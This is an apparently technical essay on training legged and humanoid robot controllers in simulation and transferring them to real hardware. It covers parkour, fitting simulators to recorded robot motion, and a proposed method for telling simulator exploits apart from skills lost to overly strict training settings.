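A humanoid can get over an obstacle in more ways than a quadruped can, and the best way often involves its arms. In *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-meter-tall G1 to climb onto a 1.25-meter wall, which it did in 3.63 seconds. It also vaulted a 40-centimeter obstacle at a peak speed of 3.4 meters per second. In another run, it moved through an obstacle course for 60 seconds, choosing skills based on what its depth camera detected.

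The robot still climbed and vaulted with many of the usual restrictions in place. The experts trained with penalties for abrupt actions, collisions and approaching the joint limits, and an episode ended early if the robot strayed too far from the motion it was copying. Training used light randomization.

Recorded human motion replaced much of the search for workable movements. The researchers joined short recordings of climbs and vaults to recordings of walking and running, with many approach distances, and trained expert policies to follow the combined motions. In simulation, a policy trained only to follow speed commands, without recordings, cleared a 36-centimeter obstacle every time but never a 58-centimeter one. It kept trying to step over and never learned to use its arms.

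Even with recordings, the expert for the high wall failed unless training concentrated on the parts of the motion where it kept failing. Exploration was difficult, so Wu and colleagues also let all the experts make larger changes to the joint targets than the usual settings allow.

The policy became too cautious later, when a single camera-based network learned to imitate the experts. With imitation alone, it cleared a 76-centimeter obstacle in 3 percent of simulated trials at 1 meter per second. It put its hands in the right place but stalled before pulling itself up, because it didn't produce the short burst of torque the expert used.

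A simplified example shows how imitation can fail to reproduce such a burst. Suppose a climb takes 100 control steps and the burst lasts three. If the policy's target falls short by 0.3 radians in each of those three steps, the squared errors add up to 0.27. For a policy that is off by 0.05 radians at every step of the climb, they add up to 0.25. The imitation loss is therefore nearly the same for both policies, even though the first fails to climb and the second may well succeed.

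Wu and colleagues solved this by adding reinforcement learning during imitation, which raised the success rate to 95 percent. A simple reward for staying up and making progress was enough to reach 90 percent. Both versions had the same simulated motors and obstacles, so the missing torque came from how the policy had learned, and raising a torque limit wouldn't have helped.

In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 90-centimeter humanoid tended to stop in front of stepping stones and narrow beams to avoid falling. An ordinary reward for following the commanded speed never overcame this, so the researchers added a fixed bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command. At a command of 1 meter per second, the robot could slow to 0.3 meters per second to place its feet carefully and still collect the full bonus, but it got no bonus for standing still.

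The robot did not need easy physics to learn to cross the difficult terrain. Its training still included random pushes, friction as low as a fifth of its normal value, and rebounds at up to 80 percent of the impact speed.

For climbing and vaulting, the researchers made the task easier rather than loosening the robot's motor limits. A policy first learned to copy a human climbing a 45-centimeter obstacle. The researchers recorded its best simulated attempt, raised both the obstacle and the recorded motion by 5 to 10 centimeters, and trained a new policy to copy the adjusted motion. Repeating this raised the height the robot could climb to 75 centimeters. Every new recording came from a simulated robot that obeyed its motor limits, so no stage relied on extra torque that had to be removed later.

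Recordings of human movement have also made soft obstacles less important. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead researcher as *Robot Parkour Learning*, taught a G1 to vault and dive-roll over obstacles. It describes no soft-obstacle stage, and it kept penalties for high torque, abrupt actions and unwanted contact. Instead, the team recorded people moving over real obstacles and scanned the obstacles at the same time. Training could then start from the middle of a vault, so the policy could practice the landing before it had learned the take-off.

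### Letting mistakes run longer

When Wang and colleagues made OmniXtreme's starting positions worse, they also relaxed its termination thresholds so that the robot could practice recovering. With the old thresholds, many of the harder episodes would have ended before the robot could get back to the motion.

Wu and colleagues loosened the constraint for a different reason. A person can clear a hurdle with either leg in front, but a recording shows only one. If the camera-based policy leads with the other leg, it may clear the hurdle and still be far from the reference motion. The usual threshold of 0.5 meters would have counted that as a failure, so they gradually raised it to 1 meter during training.

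Chen and colleagues gave an episode a 1 percent chance of ending at each step once their walking robot tilted more than 63 degrees. At 50 steps per second, the robot has an average of two seconds to recover, and about 60 percent of the time it has at least one second. Hard impacts and torso contact normally ended an episode immediately, but at any given time a random tenth of the simulated robots were exempt from this rule.

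In OmniXtreme, the motor limits became stricter while the termination conditions became more lenient. This makes sense because the finished policy has to respect the real motors' limits, whereas a threshold on tracking error exists only in training. Relaxing that threshold doesn't give the simulated robot strength that the real one lacks, although the policy may then learn a motion less faithful to the recording. Rules about hard impacts need more care because such impacts can break a real robot.

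### When a loose search goes wrong

Loosening constraints can produce a motion that fails when they are tightened again. Tao and colleagues tried to teach their character to get up slowly by copying a slowed-down version of the strong character's motion. This failed at low speeds because the original motion was too dynamic. After the strength schedule produced a calmer motion, the character could copy it at a fifth of the speed and even pause partway through. Slow standing would have looked impossible if they had gone straight from the loosest setting to the strictest.

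A policy that has learned a difficult skill may still need some restriction to keep it usable. Wu and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of imitation from 100 to 10 percent and then held it there. When they removed imitation completely and continued with reinforcement learning alone, the robot often became jittery and moved unnaturally.

The final limits matter most for a real robot. If they are lower than what the motors can deliver, the strict stage can remove a skill the robot could have used, however well the loose stage worked. Tao and colleagues' schedule would tend to do this because it keeps weakening the character until learning becomes too slow. That suits an animator who wants low-effort, natural motion, but on a robot the schedule should stop at the torque the motors can deliver.

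## Replacing safety margins with measured robot behavior

Manufacturers don't always publish what a robot's motors can deliver, and finding out takes measurement. Engineers can guess low and accept the safety margin, or they can use system identification, which means recording the robot's motion and adjusting the simulator until it matches. System identification takes more work than widening the range of simulated values, but it can raise a motor limit as well as lower it.

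### Fitting Spot's simulator to recordings

In the Spot refit described earlier, Miller and colleagues first trained a policy with default simulator values and tried it on the real robot. The joints produced less torque than expected, the legs swung too slowly, and the joints overshot their targets.

To find better values, the researchers ran four command sequences on Spot, five times each. The robot ran forward at 4 meters per second, moved at moderate speed in each of the six directions it accepts, followed random commands, and followed commands from a person. The researchers then gave simulated robots the same commands.

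Miller and colleagues compared how often each joint angle, joint speed and policy output occurred in the real and simulated robots, regardless of when. Comparing the robots moment by moment would not have worked well, because small differences in each footstep soon put them out of sync. It would also have meant starting the simulation in exactly the real robot's state, including its body height, which Spot's sensors don't measure directly.

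They used two measures of the difference. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the values in one set have to move to match the other. For n values of a single quantity, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where x stands for the real values and y for the simulated ones. If a real knee moves at 2, 4 and 9 radians per second and a simulated one at 10, 3 and 5, sorting pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 9 with 10, so the distance is 1.

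The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity function k, which is typically near 1 for close values and near 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two sets have the same distribution, real values are as similar to simulated ones as to each other, and the result is close to zero. The second measure may be unnecessary. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) reports good results with the Wasserstein distance alone, averaged over the joints of a Unitree Go2 quadruped.

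Miller and colleagues then searched for simulator values that made these differences small. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries a group of candidates, scores them, and draws the next group from around the best ones. With 10 candidates in each of 100 rounds, it tried 1,000 sets of eight values:

| Parameter | Start of search | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Hip friction | 0 | 0.008 N·m |
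| Knee friction | 0 | 0.180 N·m |
| Torque limits | ±70 N·m | 97.0 and −108.8 N·m |
| Speeds at which torque starts to fall | 0 | 9.5 and −8.3 rad/s |
| Speeds at which torque reaches zero | ±20 rad/s | 25.0 and −22.2 rad/s |

The change is larger than it appears from the torque limits alone. If torque falls linearly between the two speeds, the starting values allow 35 newton-meters at 10 radians per second, and the fitted values allow 94. The search raised the simulated limits, although the real robot's weak torque and slow legs might have led an engineer to lower them.

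A search like this can raise a limit only if the recordings contain evidence that the limit is too low. The simulator's limit doesn't apply to the real robot, so when a policy commands more torque than the limit allows, the real motor delivers it and the recordings stop matching the simulation. If the policy has learned never to command that much, the recordings look the same whether or not the real motor could deliver more. The fast running sequence was therefore probably important for fitting Spot's limits.

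After a single round of recording and refitting, followed by retraining with the new values, Spot sustained 5.2 meters per second, more than three times the 1.6 of its default controller.

The researchers who trained Spot didn't randomize joint friction, stiffness, damping, torque limits, limb mass, action scale or ground bounciness, and they applied no outside forces to the body during training. They set the control delay to 5 milliseconds after measuring the real delay. They varied the terrain, body mass and ground friction, and applied sudden velocity changes to the robot. The real Spot recovered from slips on soapy plexiglass, even after one of its knees hit the ground, so this limited randomization didn't leave it fragile. But without a more heavily randomized policy for comparison, we can't tell how much speed the fixed values gained.

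### A power limit shared by all the joints

The refitted simulator still overestimated how fast Spot could swing its legs. In a test that accelerated the robot to 4 meters per second, both the old and new policies struggled to produce enough negative knee torque during the leg swing, so the real legs swung more slowly than the simulated ones. Miller and colleagues attribute this to limits on how Spot distributes electrical power, which their simulator didn't include. The new policy handled the shortfall better, with steadier joint commands than the old one.

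The paper identifies this as the main remaining hardware bottleneck, but it may not be what limited the top speed to 5.2 meters per second. Speed commands went up to only 5.5 meters per second, so the policy was never trained to run much faster.

ANYmal had a similar problem. In *Towards bridging the gap*, a running policy reached about 4 meters per second in simulation but only about 3 on the robot, where the battery current hit its 32-ampere limit. At 48 volts, that limit allows about 1,500 watts for the whole robot. A joint producing 60 newton-meters at 6 radians per second needs 360 watts, ignoring losses, so the battery could supply only about four of the twelve joints at that level.

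Modeling the battery's total power limit in simulation would prevent the overload without weakening each joint. Giving every joint an equal share of about 128 watts would also prevent it, but then a knee couldn't use more than that even when the other joints were idle.

### Measuring the joints in the air

To fit ANYmal's simulator, the researchers hung the robot from a frame, commanded its joints to swing back and forth at gradually rising frequencies for about 20 seconds, and recorded the angles. With the body fixed and the legs touching nothing, small errors can't alter the timing of a foot's contact with the ground, so the simulated and recorded angles can be compared moment by moment.

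CMA-ES then fitted four values for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and a constant error in the measured angle) and one delay for the whole robot, for a total of 49 values on a robot with twelve joints. For each of the three main robots, the search took 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics card.

*Towards bridging the gap* explains why the search should not also fit the PD controller's gains. Ignoring friction, delay and angle errors, a joint obeys

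I a + d ω = Kp (θ_target − θ) − Kd ω

where I is its inertia, a its angular acceleration and d its damping. Doubling I, d, Kp and Kd leaves the motion unchanged, so no recording of joint angles can distinguish the two versions. The researchers therefore used the known gains.

The recorded motions also affect which values a search can separate. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) designs motions to make the values easier to separate. On the Booster K1 humanoid, the resulting values gave more accurate predictions of real movements not used in the fit.

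Fitted values can be physically wrong even when the simulator matches the robot well. On Tytan, a quadruped built at ETH Zurich, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what the researchers expected from the motor and its software. They attribute this partly to errors in the modeled inertia of the leg, which the fitted value compensated for.

An ANYmal policy trained without a motor model failed after about 3 seconds of forward walking, and a crane had to catch the robot. A policy trained with the fitted values averaged about 0.85 meters per second when commanded to walk at 1 meter per second. A third policy, trained with a neural-network model of the motors, walked equally fast, but building that model required torque measurements and more data. None of the three policies was trained with randomized dynamics, so measurement replaced a safety margin that the unfitted simulator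 would have needed.

In the hanging test, the frame allowed ANYmal's legs to swing at no more than 2 hertz, and the fit didn't include ground contact or voltage and current limits. An engineer who wants the robot to sprint still needs a torque-speed envelope from another source, such as the motor measurements behind BlackPanther2's model.

### ASAP: learning a correction to the actions

Fitting parameters works only if the simulator has a parameter for whatever is wrong. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to correct the simulator.

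The researchers first trained policies in simulation to copy human movements on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Policies learning a jump often failed early and then learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for a bad landing. The researchers therefore began by ending an attempt only when the robot deviated more than 1.5 meters from the recorded motion, and gradually tightened this limit to 0.3 meters.

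Next they ran the policies on the robot and recorded its movements with onboard sensors and motion-capture cameras. Replaying the recorded actions in simulation produced different movements. A second network then learned a correction Δa that made the simulated robot follow the real one:

next state = simulator(state, a + Δa)

The network earned reward for reproducing the real robot's next state and lost reward for large corrections. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong and the simulated robot completes a jump that the real one can't. The network can then learn to weaken the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too.

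Finally, the researchers froze the correction and continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator. The finished policy ran on the robot without the correction, because the real robot already has the dynamics that the correction imitates.

A correction that changes the joint targets can't easily compensate for a torque cap that is too low. The simulator still clips the resulting torque, so the cap has to be corrected separately.

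Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with other methods by training in the Isaac Gym simulator and testing in two others, Isaac Sim and Genesis. The table gives the average position error in millimeters for the hardest motions.

| Method | Isaac Sim | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 148 | 175 |
| System identification | 165 | 186 |
| Learned correction to the predicted state | 137 | 190 |
| ASAP | 129 | 129 |

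System identification did worse than no adaptation, but it adjusted only the body's center of mass, its mass and the PD gains. If the simulators differed mainly in other ways, such as how they calculate contact, adjusting these values could easily make the match worse. The result is therefore weak evidence against fits like Spot's, which adjusted friction and motor limits. ASAP's advantage was also small on easier motions in Isaac Sim. On medium ones, its error was 112 millimeters, compared with 115 for system identification and 114 for no adaptation.

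To test whether any disturbance would have helped as much as ASAP, Gao and colleagues continued training policies with random noise added to the actions and tested them in Genesis. Moderate noise led to lower error than no further training, but not as low as ASAP's 126 millimeters. The paper gives the lowest error with noise as 150 millimeters in one place and 173 in another. As the paper describes it, the noise was never negative, so it pushed every joint target in one direction. The comparison didn't include wider domain randomization.

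On the real G1, ASAP reduced the error from 61 to 50 millimeters for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimeters for a celebration that involves balancing on one leg. The correction wasn't trained on recordings of the celebration, so it carried over to at least one new motion. In the hardware test, the policies were compared only with their earlier versions, so the results don't show that ASAP beats system identification or randomization on a real robot.

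### Choosing between parameters and a learned correction

The better method depends on what is wrong with the simulator. Dao and Fern tested this by creating known errors in a simulated Go2. When the simulators differed only in joint friction and rotor inertia, fitting those six values recovered them closely, and further training brought the policy close to one trained with the true values. Learned corrections, which had many more values to adjust, left the policy no better or made it worse.

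The result reversed when Dao and Fern attached a simulated spring to one joint. No combination of friction and inertia behaves like a spring, and policies trained with the fitted values performed far worse than the original. Learned corrections improved the policy, and the best ones worked about as well as training with the actual spring.

They then tied a spring to a real Go2's right hind leg and recorded 64 four-second runs. In tests meant to cover about 2 meters, the original policy drifted by more than 2 meters and failed completely in one sideways direction. A policy trained with a learned torque correction drifted by about 0.4 meters at worst.

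Comparing distributions also made the parameter fits less sensitive to bad data. With strong torque noise and recordings shifted by up to a tenth of a second, the fitted values were off by 19 percent on average. Matching the same joint measurements moment by moment gave an average error of 86 percent.

### Making the motors match the simulator

A robot's motor software can also make the real joints behave like simple simulated ones. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, train policies with an idealized joint:

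I a = Kp (θ_target − θ) − D ω + f

Here D is the damping and f is the torque from outside forces. On the robot, software calculates the motor command that should produce the same motion, then corrects any remaining error 500 times a second. Another component estimates disturbances such as friction and cancels them.

Feedback reduces the effect of errors in the motor model. If the motor's response differs from the model by a fraction ΔP, the error in the joint's motion is roughly

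ΔP / (1 + PK)

where P is the motor's response and K is the strength of the feedback. If PK is 9, a 50 percent error in the model causes only a 5 percent error in the motion.

On a real seven-joint arm tracing a figure eight, the average deviation from the simulated path was 1.3 millimeters, compared with 37 millimeters for the factory controller. Much of that gap was due to the factory controller's poor tracking, since a hand-tuned PD controller deviated by only 4.7 millimeters. Yamamori and colleagues also tried ASAP's method on the arm and found it not much better than the factory controller. But they trained its correction on single steps of a sixtieth of a second, whereas Gao and colleagues got their best results with one-second sequences. Dao and Fern also found single steps unreliable for learned corrections.

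The method needs a rough motor model but no recordings of the task. It worked on a wheeled robot climbing a slope and a walking humanoid, although the humanoid's training still varied ground friction, joint stiffness and other properties. The researchers haven't tested it on running or jumping.

Software can't give a motor more torque or speed than it can produce, so the ideal joint must stay within those limits. The ideal joint can also be too slow. With the values listed for the humanoid's motors, it lags a slowly moving target by about D/Kp, or 63 milliseconds. If the motors could respond faster, the ideal joint would itself be a conservative setting. The method also treats each joint's inertia as constant, which is reasonable for the highly geared motors in these tests but less so for the low-geared motors common in agile legged robots.

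### The cost of recording agile motions

Recording jumps and kicks strains the robot. The G1's motors overheated quickly while Gao and colleagues recorded, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. They chose the ankles partly because the linkages there are hard to model. They therefore did not directly correct any simulator errors at the knees or hips during a jump.

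Other methods need less data, but they may not change the behavior the policy has learned. *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy into a planner, which predicts how the robot should move next, and a second network that converts this plan into actions. It then updates only the second network, using about two minutes of data from the robot. This let a Booster T1 humanoid pull a 6-kilogram laundry basket across a finish line, which it hadn't managed before. The planner stays the same, so if it has learned to walk around a gap, the update can help the robot do so more precisely but is unlikely to make it jump.

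Recordings are most reliable for movements similar to those they contain. Dao and Fern aim for a simulator that is accurate around the policy's own behavior, not everywhere. If a robot has never jumped, recordings of its walk are less reliable for simulating jumps because they contain no hard push-offs or landings. Gao and colleagues could record jumps because their uncorrected policies already made the real G1 jump.

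Fitted physical values can remain useful somewhat beyond the recorded motions. Spot's recordings included commands of up to 4 meters per second, and the retrained policy ran at 5.2 meters per second. ANYmal's recordings came from legs swinging in the air, yet its policies could walk, run and balance on two legs. Joint friction, for example, applies in all these movements, whereas a neural network's corrections may be poor for movements unlike its training data. But even well-fitted values don't account for limits that the simulator leaves out, such as the current limit of ANYmal's battery.

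An engineer can extend the recordings gradually by fitting the simulator to a small hop, retraining for a slightly larger one, and recording again. Miller and colleagues note that their procedure can be repeated this way, though they needed only one round. The real robot can't work up to a wide gap gradually, because a jump that lands slightly short ends in a fall. The first recordings could instead come from jumps across a line on flat ground, where landing short does no harm.

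## How to tell a prevented exploit from a lost skill

If a robot trained under strict settings doesn't jump, the settings may have removed an exploit, a legitimate skill or both. No published standard exists for finding out which. The following procedure combines checks that research groups have used separately, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

### Exploit premium and skill loss

An engineer trains one policy under loose settings and another under strict ones, with the same reward, network and amount of training. Both policies then run in the reference environment, which is either the real robot or a more accurate simulator that neither policy trained in. The results give two differences:

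exploit premium = loose policy's score in its own simulator − loose policy's reference score

skill loss = loose policy's reference score − strict policy's reference score

The exploit premium is how much performance the loose policy loses outside its simulator. The skill loss is the loose policy's advantage over the strict policy under the same trusted conditions. If the skill loss is negative, the strict policy did better.

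The engineer needs a score that can be measured both in simulation and on the real robot. Shin and colleagues computed the difference between simulated and real reward for Hound, which is close to an exploit premium. They had to leave out the reward terms that depend on foot contact, because contact estimates on the real robot were noisy at high speed. For a jump, a convenient score is the widest gap the robot clears in at least eight of ten attempts.

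One training run per setting isn't enough to compare settings reliably. *PhySA* (2026), a method for smoother humanoid movement, reduced joint acceleration by 59.5 percent in a single run, but three replication runs averaged a 7.2 percent reduction, too little to distinguish from chance. If jump distances vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/5), or about 6 centimeters. Five runs per setting would then be enough to detect a skill loss of 20 centimeters, but not one of 5 centimeters.

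### Three invented jumps

The robots and numbers in this table are invented. Each score is the widest gap cleared, in meters.

| | Loose, own simulator | Loose, reference | Strict, reference | Exploit premium | Skill loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Robot B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Robot C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| Robot C, loose policy after fine-tuning | – | 0.50 | 0.35 | – | 0.15 |

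Robot A jumps only half as high in the reference environment as in simulation, and the strict policy does slightly better there. The strict settings prevented an exploit, apparently without removing any skill. Robot B jumps nearly as high in the reference environment as in simulation, so the strict settings reduced its legitimate jump height by 20 centimeters.

Robot C's loose policy fails at every gap in the reference environment, but after further training under accurate physics, it clears 50 centimeters. It might have learned a usable jump that depended on a final burst of knee torque the real motors can't supply, and then replaced the burst with a deeper crouch. The initial failure alone therefore doesn't show that the strict settings removed only an exploit.

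A robot has the skill if any policy could make the jump within its hardware limits, so a failed transfer shows only that one policy doesn't work on it. A better estimate of skill loss is therefore the best reference score of any known policy minus the strict policy's score. This is a lower bound, because an untried policy might score higher. Robot A's result is provisional for the same reason, and its loose policy should get the same fine-tuning.

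Robot C also shows that strict settings can prevent an exploit and remove a skill at the same time. The loose policy's motion reached 60 centimeters in simulation but could not do so on the real robot. However, the robot was capable of 50 centimeters, and the strict policy managed only 35.

Fine-tuning gives the loose policy more practice, so the strict policy needs the same additional training under accurate physics as a control. If it also reaches 50 centimeters, the loose stage was unnecessary, although the strict settings still limited the original policy. If it stays at 35, the loose policy probably learned a motion that is too hard to discover when starting from the strict policy. The simulator used for fine-tuning can't also serve as the reference environment, because the policy may have learned to exploit its errors.

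Sometimes a policy trained in a loose simulator can't run in the accurate one. Apollo's idealized simulator left out the closed linkages in the robot's joints and used lower gains, so the real robot's controller would have responded differently to the same policy output. Transferring postures instead of actions, as Morgenstein and colleagues did, is another way to test whether a loosely trained motion has a workable version.

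### Choosing a reference environment

The real robot is the most direct reference, but its score depends on where it runs. With the same command, Hound reached 6.5 meters per second on a treadmill and 5.9 on an athletics track. Shin and colleagues suspect the track's softer surface caused the difference. Both policies therefore have to run on the same ground, with the same battery charge and starting position.

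When an experiment needs too many trials for hardware, a second simulator can stand in for the robot. For two of its three groups of tasks, *SimEX* (2026) has a coding agent develop robot behavior in MuJoCo, then tests that behavior in Isaac Sim, which has different physics code, contact calculations and object models. The agent can't inspect the test simulator's source code or internal state, so it can't tailor the behavior to errors it finds there.

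Testing in both directions gives more information. *UniLab* (2026) trained policies in each of two simulators and scored every policy in both, using the reward weights it was trained with, so any change in a policy's score came from the simulator. The average error in joint position changed by at most 3 millimeters for a dance but by up to 19 for a wall flip, so the simulators differed most on the most acrobatic of these motions. If policies from simulator X fail in Y while policies from Y work in X, then X probably allows something that Y doesn't. A test on the real robot is still needed to show which simulator is right.

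A failure in the second simulator can also come from a mismatched setting. *SKooP* (2026) trained policies in Isaac Gym with its default rotor inertia of zero, so the spinning part of the motor added no resistance to changes in speed. The same value caused failures in MuJoCo, but the policies completed their test runs there with a small positive inertia. An engineer who recorded only the failures could have mistaken them for an exploit premium.

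Contact errors can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes benchmark trials in which a robot put an object in the right place, the contact calculation ejected it, and the benchmark counted a failure. The cause was a fixed collision-detection threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, and a smaller threshold removed the problem. An error like this in the reference environment lowers the loose policy's score, which inflates the exploit premium and can hide a skill loss. Isaac Lab and SAPIEN, another common simulator, both use PhysX, so moving a policy from one to the other is a weak test for contact errors.

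Before relying on a simulator, an engineer can check how well it predicts a few real results. *Physical AI* (2026) describes two measures. One is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. The other is a penalty for ranking two policies in the wrong order, which grows with the gap between their real success rates. Ranking is especially important when checking for a lost skill, because this means comparing two policies, and the correlation can be high even if the simulator reverses their order.

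A few paired trials can also correct a success rate measured over many simulated trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 500 simulated trials. The engineer then runs 20 further setups both in simulation and on the real robot, and the policy succeeds 16 times in simulation and 12 times in reality. The simulated success rate is too high by an estimated 20 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 60 percent. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 pairs.

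### Recording the push-off

Logs can show which part of the physics an exploit depends on, as long as they cover the moment when the exploit happens. The push-off for a jump may last 0.1 seconds of a 20-second episode, or 0.5 percent. Even if 99.5 percent of a policy's commands are feasible, the jump may depend entirely on the infeasible 0.5 percent.

At each joint, the engineer compares the simulated torque and speed with the motor's measured envelope. The hypothetical motor described earlier can deliver only 60 newton-meters at 14 radians per second, so it could not reproduce a simulated push that uses 80 newton-meters at that speed.

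Even 60 newton-meters may be too much if several joints must produce it at the same time. At 14 radians per second, each knee would use 840 watts, and four knees would need almost 3,400, more than twice the roughly 1,500 watts that ANYmal's battery could supply. The log therefore has to include the robot's total power as well as each joint's torque and speed.

Landing has to be checked separately. Shin and colleagues recorded Hound's torque and speed over one 0.25-second stride at 6.5 meters per second. The measurements were close to the simulated values, even during braking just after the foot landed, when the motor operated at the edge of its envelope.

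For contact, the important measurement is how far solid objects overlap. In the peg-in-hole test of the Midas simulator, Chen and colleagues compared each inserted cylinder's position with the 5 millimeters of clearance. Most of the insertions Bullet had counted as successful were geometrically impossible. Overlap can also cause false failures. When a simulated gripper in Bullet picked up a cup with 2-millimeter walls, one jaw passed through the wall and the cup stuck to the gripper, which couldn't put it down.

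To estimate how much one error contributes to the exploit premium, an engineer can correct only that error and rerun the loose policy without retraining. If Robot A's jump shrank from 0.60 to 0.42 meters under accurate motor limits, the inaccurate limits would account for 0.18 meters of its 0.30-meter premium. The other 0.12 meters would have to come from something else, such as friction or delay. Shin and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they tested a loosely trained policy with the motor limits switched on.

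Infeasible torque in a log shows that the recorded motion can't work as it stands. As with Robot C, a similar motion might.

### Proving that the robot can jump

One successful jump by any controller proves that the robot can make the jump, at least under those conditions. The controller can be the manufacturer's or a policy trained for a different project, and it doesn't have to be practical for everyday use.

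If no jump has succeeded, an engineer can look for one with trajectory optimization, which calculates a sequence of positions and torques that satisfies the equations of motion and the robot's limits. The result is reliable only if those limits are modeled accurately. Shin and colleagues point out that earlier planning for the MIT Humanoid's acrobatics used measured motor curves but didn't model the motors' braking region. Such a plan could include a landing the robot can't perform, even if the take-off is feasible.

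If the optimizer finds nothing, that doesn't prove the jump is impossible. Problems with changing foot contacts are usually nonconvex. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that in a nonconvex problem, a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions may not be the best solution, or even a local minimum.

Motion capture is weaker evidence because it shows what a human body can do, not what the robot can do. A policy may also copy a recorded motion well in simulation but fail on the robot, as OmniXtreme's did with acrobatics before Wang and colleagues trained the correction policy. The later successes on hardware were what showed that the robot could perform those motions.

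Proving that *no* policy can jump requires a physical bound. To carry its center of mass a distance R through the air and land at the same height, a robot needs at least mgR/2 of kinetic energy at take-off. If its body moves a distance d during the push, its legs can do at most Fd of work, where F is their greatest total force. A standing jump is therefore impossible unless

F/mg ≥ R/(2d)

To travel 60 centimeters through the air after a 15-centimeter push, the robot's legs must push with at least twice its weight. If measurements show that the motors can produce only 1.8 times its weight, the simulated jump was an exploit, and no training method can recover it. This minimum leaves out the energy needed to lift the body during the push, so a robot that meets it may still be unable to jump that far. A running start or a spring in the leg would change the calculation.

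An engineer can also use a policy that jumps successfully to help explain why the strict policy never learned to jump. The engineer runs the successful policy in the strict simulator and calculates its average reward. In the earlier gap example, walking around earned 4. If jumping averages 3.25 under the strict settings, walking around was better. If it averages 8.5, jumping was worthwhile but training failed to find it. If the policy can't jump at all under the strict settings, they may have made the jump impossible, but the engineer should train the policy under them before concluding this.

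### Relaxing one setting at a time

After finding a lost skill, the engineer looks for the setting responsible by changing one strict setting to its measured value, retraining, and testing again in the reference environment. Removing the limit altogether would introduce a new exploit. The engineer should also try changing the reward weights, since a badly weighted reward can stop a robot from jumping even when the simulated physics is perfectly accurate.

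To test six settings one at a time, the engineer needs seven versions, including the original, or 35 training runs at five runs each. Hound's policy took about 6 hours to train on one graphics card, so 35 runs would take about nine days. The Noetix humanoid's policy took about 15 hours on eight cards, according to Huang and colleagues, so 35 runs would take about 22 days. Testing every combination of the six settings would take 64 versions and, for Hound, 80 days.

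Relaxing settings one at a time can miss the cause when two settings each block the same skill. If a jump needs both more torque and a faster action filter, relaxing either setting alone may leave the robot at 35 centimeters, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither setting was responsible. Starting from accurate settings and tightening one at a time would identify both, because either change would ruin the jump. If the two settings block the jump only in combination, the relaxing test identifies them instead, because relaxing either one restores the jump.

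*ECO* (2026), which presents a method for energy-efficient humanoid walking, makes this kind of comparison by testing different sets of constraints. Removing a limit on foot contact velocity let episodes last longer, but performance was still worse than with only two constraints. The skill lost to one limit can therefore depend on how many others remain.

### Multipliers as the price of a limit

Some training methods estimate the cost of a limit as they go. They maximize the expected reward E[R] while keeping the expected value of some cost C, such as energy per episode, below a budget β. The policy trains on the modified reward R − λC, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. After each round, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

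λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − β))

Here η is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls toward zero while it stays below. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on searching knowledge graphs, gives the standard result for what it means at the optimum:

λ = dJ*/dβ

where J* is the best achievable reward. The multiplier is the *price* of the limit, or the extra reward from loosening it by one unit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) supports the use of multipliers by showing that, under suitable conditions, the multiplier problem has the same best value as the original constrained one.

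A multiplier accurately predicts the effect of changing a limit only when the change is small. Lee gives a simple example that minimizes (x − 2)² with the limit x ≤ 1. The best choice is x = 1, where the function equals 1 and the multiplier is 2. Raising the limit by 0.01 should lower the minimum by about 0.02, and the actual decrease is 0.0199. But raising the limit by 1 lowers the minimum by only 1, not 2, and raising it further has no effect because x = 2 is already ideal.

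A zero multiplier doesn't rule out the torque limit as the cause of a lost jump, which is a serious weakness when searching for one. If a robot walks around every gap and never uses much torque, raising its torque limit slightly doesn't increase its reward, so the multiplier is zero. A larger increase might still make a jump possible.

When two limits restrict the same motion, the algorithm can also divide the penalty weight between them arbitrarily. Lee shows that redundant constraints can have infinitely many valid sets of multipliers. On a robot, a torque cap and a narrow range of joint targets may both restrict the same push from the knee, and the algorithm could assign most of the weight to either one.

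Multipliers also take time to settle. *ECO* started them at zero and tested learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With a low rate, the multiplier rose slowly and the robot exceeded its energy limit early in training. A low multiplier at that stage reflects the learning rate more than how much the limit reduces the robot's reward.

To compare limits measured in different units, the engineer can multiply the reward gained per unit of loosening by the distance between the strict setting and the measured value. If loosening the torque cap adds 0.02 reward points per newton-meter and the cap is 20 newton-meters too low, correcting it adds about 0.4 points. But this is reward in the training simulator, where loosening a limit that blocks an exploit can also add a lot of reward. Only a test in the reference environment can show whether loosening the limit recovers a legitimate skill.

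### Why the best simulated score is too high

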